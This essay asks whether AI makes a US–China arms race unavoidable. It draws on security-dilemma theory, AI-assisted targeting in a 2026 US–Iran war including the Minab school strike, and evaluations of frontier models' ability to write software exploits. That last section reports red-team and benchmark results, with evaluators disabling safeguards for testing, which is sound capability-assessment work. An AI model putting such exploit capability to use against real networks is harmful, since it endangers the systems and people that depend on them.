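# Does AI multiply national power so much that a US–China arms race is hard to avoid?

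## The argument for an unavoidable race, and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. Many officials, company heads and researchers believe the two countries have entered an AI arms race that neither can safely leave. An arms race here means a build-up in which each side's effort drives the other's. Ordinary commercial competition is different, because Google and OpenAI would be building better models to win customers from each other even if China had no AI industry.

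The reasoning behind the claim has four steps:

1. AI multiplies power. A state with better AI gets more out of the soldiers, factories, laboratories and spies it already has.
2. A large enough lead could be decisive. The state that held it could impose its will on all the others, nuclear powers included.
3. Neither state can be sure that the other has stopped.
4. So each keeps going, even if both would prefer to stop.

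The belief that AI multiplies national power is enough by itself to give a country a reason to keep building. The prospect of a decisive lead makes building more urgent, because the country that comes second might never catch up. Uncertainty about the rival rules out the obvious solution, which is for both to halt together.

### What would weaken each step

A power multiplier makes a state's existing military, economic and scientific resources more effective, whereas a new missile adds a single capability. The consultancy American Global Strategies argues in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that AI is reshaping every major dimension of national power, from the economy and the armed forces to intelligence and diplomacy. The paper urges the United States to win the race. Clancy and Naugle (2026) make a more guarded claim in *AI Sovereignty*, that if their assumptions hold, competition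 over AI may come to define how nations add to their power.

A state's power matters relative to its rival's, though, and AI can strengthen both. If AI makes one state's forces 50 per cent more effective and its rival's 40 per cent more effective, the leader gains about 7 per cent relative to its rival. So the claim would be weaker if AI made little difference in actual wars, if the economic gains stayed small, or if the gains were large but reached both countries at about the same time.

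A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Those who think such a lead is possible usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Official statements now use a similar term much more loosely. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label, as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).) The lead would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces a more capable AI, which then does the same for its successor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how such loops could form in software, AI chip quality and chip manufacturing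 capacity. They think the work AI coding agents already do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage. If the loop ran fast enough, a head start of a few months could grow into a gap that once took decades to open.

A lead in AI might not give a country a decisive military advantage. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which take time. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Spies could also pass the leader's methods to the follower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival equipped with today's AI but fail against one whose AI is only slightly behind. The advantage therefore depends on the size of the gap when the powerful systems arrive. Evidence that followers stay close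 behind would weaken the case that a lead is decisive, even if superintelligence turned out to be as powerful as its proponents expect.

Evidence of this kind can slow a race only if it persuades governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, but that foreign governments might still be extremely worried about one, because a state that had it could threaten their countries' survival.

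It is hard to know whether a rival has stopped partly because AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. Tests of what a given model can do are also imprecise. The nearest thing to a countable quantity is compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, therefore has 5,000 H100-equivalents. This figure measures only capacity, and the same machines could be answering customers' questions one week and training a military system the next. This step in the argument would be weaker if it were shown that inspectors, or a state's own satellites and intelligence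 services, can find large stocks of chips and tell what they are being used for.

The last step is the conclusion for policy, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states in its simplest form. A state that accelerates gains a decisive first-mover advantage if its competitors hold back, and avoids becoming vulnerable if they accelerate too. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. That conclusion depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes. If a government came to believe that racing might end with nobody in control of the resulting AI, it would value being first much less and might prefer mutual restraint to winning. This step would also be weaker if either the US or China turned out not to be racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and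 warn that American policy, which assumes a race, could provoke one.

### The security dilemma

The idea that two states can arm against each other without either wanting to is much older than AI. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave it its best-known treatment in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He defines a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain once needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain intended it to.

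Jervis explains the trap with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post until the stag is caught, but anyone who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt. Each hunter prefers the stag, but he will chase the rabbit if he suspects that another hunter is about to. With AI, the best outcome for both states would be a joint halt, and the worst for either would be halting while the other continued.

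In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game Jervis uses, each player most wants to keep racing while the other stops. Proof that the other side has stopped is enough to make stopping sensible in a stag hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once it makes racing on more tempting, so an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Repeating the game indefinitely eases the problem, because a player who cheats now loses cooperation later. That remedy would fail if governments believed one side could gain a decisive advantage, since the winner would have no further rounds to worry about.

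Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, of stopping while the other side continues, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates said that if the Russians got there first "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People now disagree about superintelligence in much the same way.

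Two conditions make the dilemma worse. One is that attack is easier than defence, so that a dollar spent on attacking forces takes more than a dollar to offset and whoever strikes first gains by it. The other is that offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so that a state content with things as they are buys the same equipment as an aggressor. Jervis combined them into four possible worlds:

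| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and crises can turn into war | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| Preparations look different | No dilemma, though aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs about these conditions matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 Europe's leaders thought attack had a great advantage and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that even in the table's safest case, a strong advantage for defence makes reassurance harder, because every state then buys defensive forces and peaceful states no longer stand out.

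AI fits the second condition rather well. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or help attackers exploit them, and a data centre built for commerce can also train military systems. Jervis observed that states are alarmed when a rival builds transport links with no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain them. Nearly all AI infrastructure has an obvious commercial value, so building it doesn't show whether a state has hostile plans. Jervis also thought that states could usually expect some warning, since offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to disguise. But much military AI is software, which can move from civilian to military use without any new construction that satellites could photograph.

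Whether AI makes attack easier is far less settled. Some analysts fear it could lead to new biological weapons, or to sensors good enough to find the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to contrary evidence from Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have made massed armoured assaults extremely expensive. If defence has the advantage, AI belongs in the top right of Jervis's table, where states arm and worry but have less reason to strike first.

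### From Bostrom to Trump

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea of a decisive strategic advantage into the AI debate with the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Citing the book, the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a degree of superiority that allows "complete world domination". The entry adds that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. In an online reading group on the book led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

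Public versions of the argument soon omitted the condition about speed. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, adding that it would be undesirable for anyone to have a monopoly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, again proposed a mechanism for the claim in June 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. He says this advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", because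 better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of months might be sufficient. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily.

The Gulf War analogy supports less than Aschenbrenner claims, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not. The war shows what a wide gap in conventional arms can do, but his claim about nuclear forces depends on inventions that nobody has made yet. Aschenbrenner concedes that scientific limits and practical frictions could slow things down, but maintains that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

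Within months, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something similar. Its 2024 report called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks.

Donald Trump stated the claim briefly on 13 September 2026, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that a day earlier Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump allowed that some regulation was needed, but did not want to give up the American lead over China. He gave no threshold, timetable or account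 of what the winner would gain, and left out the case in which neither country races. Jervis noticed the same gap in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building, but did not consider what would happen if neither did.

### A race without a finishing line

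The main opposing view is that AI is a general technology, closer to electricity than to the atomic bomb, and that no country can win the race once and for all. The writer Dan Wang made this case in a letter on China at the end of 2025, which Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang accepts that AI matters a great deal but doubts that it will give either country a decisive advantage. Chinese developers trail American ones, but not by years, so they would probably follow soon after any breakthrough, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the bomb. On this view, the country that uses AI across its whole economy gains the most, and that outcome isn't decided on any single date. Even American Global Strategies, which wants the United States to prevail, calls the contest "a marathon, not a sprint" and expects it to depend largely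 on worldwide adoption.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon, though they accept that a race in its military uses could form part of the competition. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre also objects to the term, because military spending on AI has grown far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. He sees something more like an ordinary security dilemma.

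That is a milder diagnosis, but it is still a security dilemma, in which states can do each other a lot of harm even without a finishing line. Roggeveen thinks the choice of metaphor depends on what one expects of AI and of the rivalry. It mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made so much difference during the Cold War.

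## AI targeting in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran

If AI already multiplies military power, the effect should be visible in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American headquarters were already using AI software daily when the war began, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

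### What the software did

The main system was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of how it works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 data sources. Before Maven, officers moved information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

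Image-recognition models search video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around possible targets for an analyst to check. Once the user picks a target, the software proposes aircraft or weapons that could hit it and compares them by distance, time to strike and fuel. The user can order the strike in the same program and watch its effects through the same sensors. CSIS describes a person watching the feeds at that last stage, so AI's part in assessing damage is the least clear. In Iran the system also suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by the technology news site The Decoder. The Guardian added that it recommended munitions and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

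Maven also contains Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Officers can ask it about the battlefield in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections from the image-recognition models. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents, and considers language models far from able to make targeting decisions. The air force officer Patricia Brennan writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that a third system, Lattice, from the arms company Anduril, combined sensor data.

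These names come mostly from journalists and analysts. In a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

The benefits that people have claimed for the software differ a good deal in kind:

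| What improved | The claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of information | From hours or days to seconds | Admiral Cooper, in DefenseScoop |
| Threat warnings to aircrew | From 20–30 minutes to 2–3 seconds | The head of Air Force Special Operations Command, in The Washington Institute |
| Speed of targeting | Tenfold from image recognition, and a further fivefold from language models | An anonymous official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, in CSIS |
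| Size of a targeting team | About 20 people doing the work of 2,000 | An assessment of army exercises in 2023–24, in CSIS |

### How much of the result was due to AI

The staff figure is the most striking but the least relevant to Iran, because it compares a domestic exercise with the American targeting team in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has published a similar comparison for this war. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and it treats the software's central role as a reasonable assumption.

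Output rose much less than the claims about speed would suggest. If the tenfold and fivefold gains multiply, targeting is now fifty times faster. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper put the opening of the campaign at nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq. CSIS says the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what was possible before Maven, which seems inconsistent with Cooper's comparison unless the two are counting different things.

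Most of the gap arises because finding targets is only one stage of an air campaign. Suppose staff officers can prepare 100 targets a day and the available aircraft can hit 400. If software makes the officers fifty times faster, they can prepare 5,000, but the aircraft can still hit only 400, so the campaign grows only fourfold. American air planning has a bottleneck of this sort. The standard cycle for planning each day's sorties has taken 72 hours for decades, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that AI could let the armed forces rethink it. Information that arrives in seconds helps most against targets that can move, such as missile launchers, and least against buildings that planners chose days earlier.

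Many of the targets were buildings. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that planners choose fixed targets from lists the United States has compiled over decades, and that the AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets. That helps explain why the first day's total was about three times the 38-day average of about 340 targets a day. Planners had months or years to prepare for the first day, and could have done much of that work without Maven.

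Wasserbly writes in *Iran conflict 2026* that the Pentagon sent "hundreds of advanced fourth and fifth-gen" aircraft, and about 50,000 American personnel were in the region by mid-March. Iran had an ageing air force and lost many of its air defences early. An American campaign without AI would still have done enormous damage, though probably with more staff and a slower response to moving targets.

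The software's accuracy was also uneven, at least until recently. Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS believes the system has improved dramatically since then, and Iran's clear skies and fixed sites probably suited it. But because of error rates like these, analysts still have to check the yellow boxes, which uses up some of the time the software saves.

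The evidence supports a narrower multiplier than the headline figures imply. AI appears to have saved a lot of labour and to have helped the force act faster against moving targets and threats to its own aircraft. The evidence that it multiplied the destruction the force caused is much weaker.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, American forces struck a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but journalists have pieced together much of what went wrong.

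The school building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Reviewers kept revalidating the site as a military target, according to a letter that Senator Kaine's office released. According to the legal journal Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of the base in February 2026, and Central Command officers took their coordinates from that data without checking newer images. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school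 strike, report reveals*, 2026).

People disagree about how much AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed only humans and said that software comparing old and new images could have caught the mistake. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on Maven among the causes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

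These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody has shown that AI chose the school. Staff seem to have relied on the software for a check it was not making, when they had fewer people to make it themselves. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm. Central Command's own team for this work had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

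American forces made errors like this long before Maven, and a single case can't show whether AI makes them more or less common. That would require the error rate across all 13,000 targets, which the Pentagon has not released. There is a little evidence from an earlier campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that these casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error.

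### Targets struck and the outcome of the war

Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. Figures from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give this some support. Caine reported on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent.

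The political result looks much worse. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers still using the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively blockaded. Trump and his vice-president had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections. Running out of targets didn't end the war either. On 11 March, when the armed forces had hit 5,500 targets, Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". They hit about 7,500 more over the next four weeks, and in July, according to the news site Axios, Cooper told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

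Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This can't fairly be blamed on AI, since the United States also failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming firepower. But it does bear on how useful a lead in AI is. The Gulf War of 1991, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model of a decisive technological lead, had an aim that force alone could achieve, which was to push an army out of Kuwait. In 2026 the United States wanted a hostile government to change its behaviour, and a large advantage in AI, aircraft and money has not been enough to impose that on a middling power without nuclear weapons. A defender of the decisive-advantage argument can reasonably reply that Maven is nowhere near superintelligence, but for the same reason the war offers no direct evidence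 for the argument's second step.

### Would the advantage last against an equal?

Iran could do little about American software. Ukraine and Russia are much more evenly matched, and in their war a new method tends to work only until the other side counters it. Small radio-controlled drones did heavy damage until both armies learned to jam the radio link. Russia then widely used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, and Ukraine followed. Both sides have also fitted drones with image-recognition software that keeps them on course for a target after the link fails. Each innovation helped whoever had it first, usually for only a matter of months, and the front line moved little.

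Camouflage is one of the cheaper ways to counter AI targeting. A Ukrainian drone maker, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are still hidden. An opponent who knows that software is being used to find tanks will cover them, build decoys or move at night.

Maven is harder to copy than a drone, so the advantage it gives might last longer. Soldiers can pick up a crashed drone and copy it within weeks, whereas Maven depends on satellites, years of collected intelligence and links between hundreds of data sources, none of which a rival can capture on the battlefield. But these dependencies also give an enemy more to attack. Most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would quickly cut in a war, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. The site adds that the Pentagon can reach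 OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or field equipment. In March, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it is still at an early stage. In a war with China, which can jam signals and threaten satellites, American commanders might lose access to Maven when they most need it.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

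On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. Its central claims are that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. Hegseth promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all domains", as quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The strategy merges several innovation offices and orders the Pentagon's digital and AI office to get data from the units that hold it. CSET considers getting this data more urgent than writing new software, because much of what the AI needs is in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit formats its own way.

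This is the reasoning behind the arms race, applied within a single ministry. Minab is an example of the harm that moving imperfectly can cause, though the failures that led to it began years before the strategy.

The United States has responded to the war by expanding Maven. On 9 March, ten days into the fighting, the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the software had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. In response to Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some commanders urge more care.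 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads American special operations, accepts that AI could determine targets but wants humans to be sure that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it", as quoted in *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets* (Toropin, 2026).

The Pentagon also discovered how much it depended on one supplier. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, while the military was using it in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. A state may have less control over its AI power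 than over its tanks, at least where private companies build the models.

Much less is public about China's armed forces. The Cipher Brief reports that China is rapidly deploying autonomous drone programmes, has included swarms in its military doctrine, and has a political system that can direct civilian AI companies to help modernise the army. It also cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, which found the army using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its healthcare system. That is a modest use, and none of this is evidence that China has a system like Maven that works in a real war. China has not fought a war since 1979. American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in their annual threat assessment in March.

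It is harder to tell what Beijing concluded from the Iran war. In 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so a Chinese build-up after the war wouldn't by itself show that the war had caused it. Chinese planners could take Maven's first day as a reason to hurry, or they could be less impressed because the strait was under blockade nine months later.

Better models may matter less here than putting ordinary ones to use. The Cipher Brief reports estimates that openly published Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, and argues that such a short lead matters little when armed forces take years to adopt new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough" the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. By that measure, the United States has gained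 experience in Iran that China lacks. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, adds that China runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the estimates. American planners who can't tell which have a reason to assume it is smaller. Chinese planners have seen Maven only from the outside, so they also have a reason to assume the worst about its capabilities.

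## AI models that find and exploit software flaws

Unlike Maven, which Palantir built for the armed forces, the AI models that can now break into computer networks are general-purpose, and their makers sell nearly the same models to programmers, lawyers and biologists. Hacking is therefore the clearest case so far of a general-purpose model gaining a military use. Intelligence agencies and armed forces already break into networks to steal secrets and disable equipment, so they can use a model that does this work without modifying it.

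The best-known example is Claude Mythos, from Anthropic, whose Claude models also run inside Maven. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a preview version but gave it only to selected technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Through Project Glasswing, the selected companies used Mythos to find and repair software flaws before anyone else could exploit them.

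### What the tests found

Mythos stood out at writing exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of something. This is a separate skill from finding the flaw.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models for hacking ability since 2023, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16.

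Anthropic's own researchers used tests that academics had designed. One, ExploitBench, contains 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard gained full control, through two flaws, and it needed its maker's private tools. On a larger test with 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

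Later versions improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 245 working exploits in 250 attempts (98 per cent) on flaws in an old version of Firefox, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and about 52 per cent for Opus 5.

These figures overstate what the models could have done to a careful organisation. The Firefox test left out the browser's outer layers of protection, and The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, weakens this objection. It describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a significant step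 up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for that test, as Anthropic did for its own, so members of the public should get much less help. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to the public and blocks most hacking work, and as Mythos, which lets vetted users do more of it. By November, organisations with a defensive purpose could apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

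### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic led its American competitors only briefly. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It was still much weaker at writing exploits, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly closed that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5 per cent on ExploitBench, against 74.2 for Mythos Preview and 78 for Mythos 5, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by the security site Penligent.

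Chinese developers took longer. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The effect of a lag of that size depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate, if the leading model can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks that take roughly three to four and a half hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat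 the trend by a wide margin, so the real gap in task length was probably larger in the spring. AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump as quickly.

A lead of a few months may also matter more in hacking than on the battlefield, because armed forces need years to adopt new software. A model can start looking for flaws as soon as it is ready, and each flaw it finds stays usable until someone fixes it. A government with a four-month head start could spend that time collecting ways into its rival's networks. It could also use the time to fix flaws in its own networks, which is why AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

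### Moonshot's 81 per cent

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published an unusually detailed account of the model's hacking ability. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among its practice tasks. The company then removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. A version trained with the removed material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, and the released version solves 81 per cent. Its predecessor from July, Kimi K3, scored 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

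Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so the removal reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction may have been small because Moonshot's filter missed some material, but more likely it was because most of the ability comes with being good at code. If so, a company that builds a better programming assistant also makes it better at hacking, which would make it harder to restrain military AI while leaving commercial AI alone.

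The 81 per cent score and Mythos Preview's 74.2 per cent come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Moonshot's test covers recent flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, gives the model a short hint, and counts a task as solved if any of three attempts gains full control. ExploitBench covers a single browser engine and gives partial credit for steps along the way. Kimi K3 scored about a third on both, but it gained full control of about a third of the targets on Moonshot's test and none on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test is probably a good deal easier.

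The older model can be compared fairly with the leading American models because, in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3 on the same tests. The results below come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), except for the American average on ExploitBench, which comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

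| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws giving full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 got slightly further through The Last Ones than Opus 4.6, a model released five months earlier, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was further behind at writing complete exploits. In July it still couldn't do what Mythos Preview could do in April. The testers ran only a small set of tests and call their findings preliminary.

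Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this claim, which rests on the company's internal test. Moonshot has since published the model's weights on Hugging Face, so other groups can run ExploitBench on it. A jump from 33 to 81 per cent in three months is good evidence that Chinese models are improving quickly at exploiting software flaws, but outsiders can't tell how far behind American models they are until someone runs that test independently.

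### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

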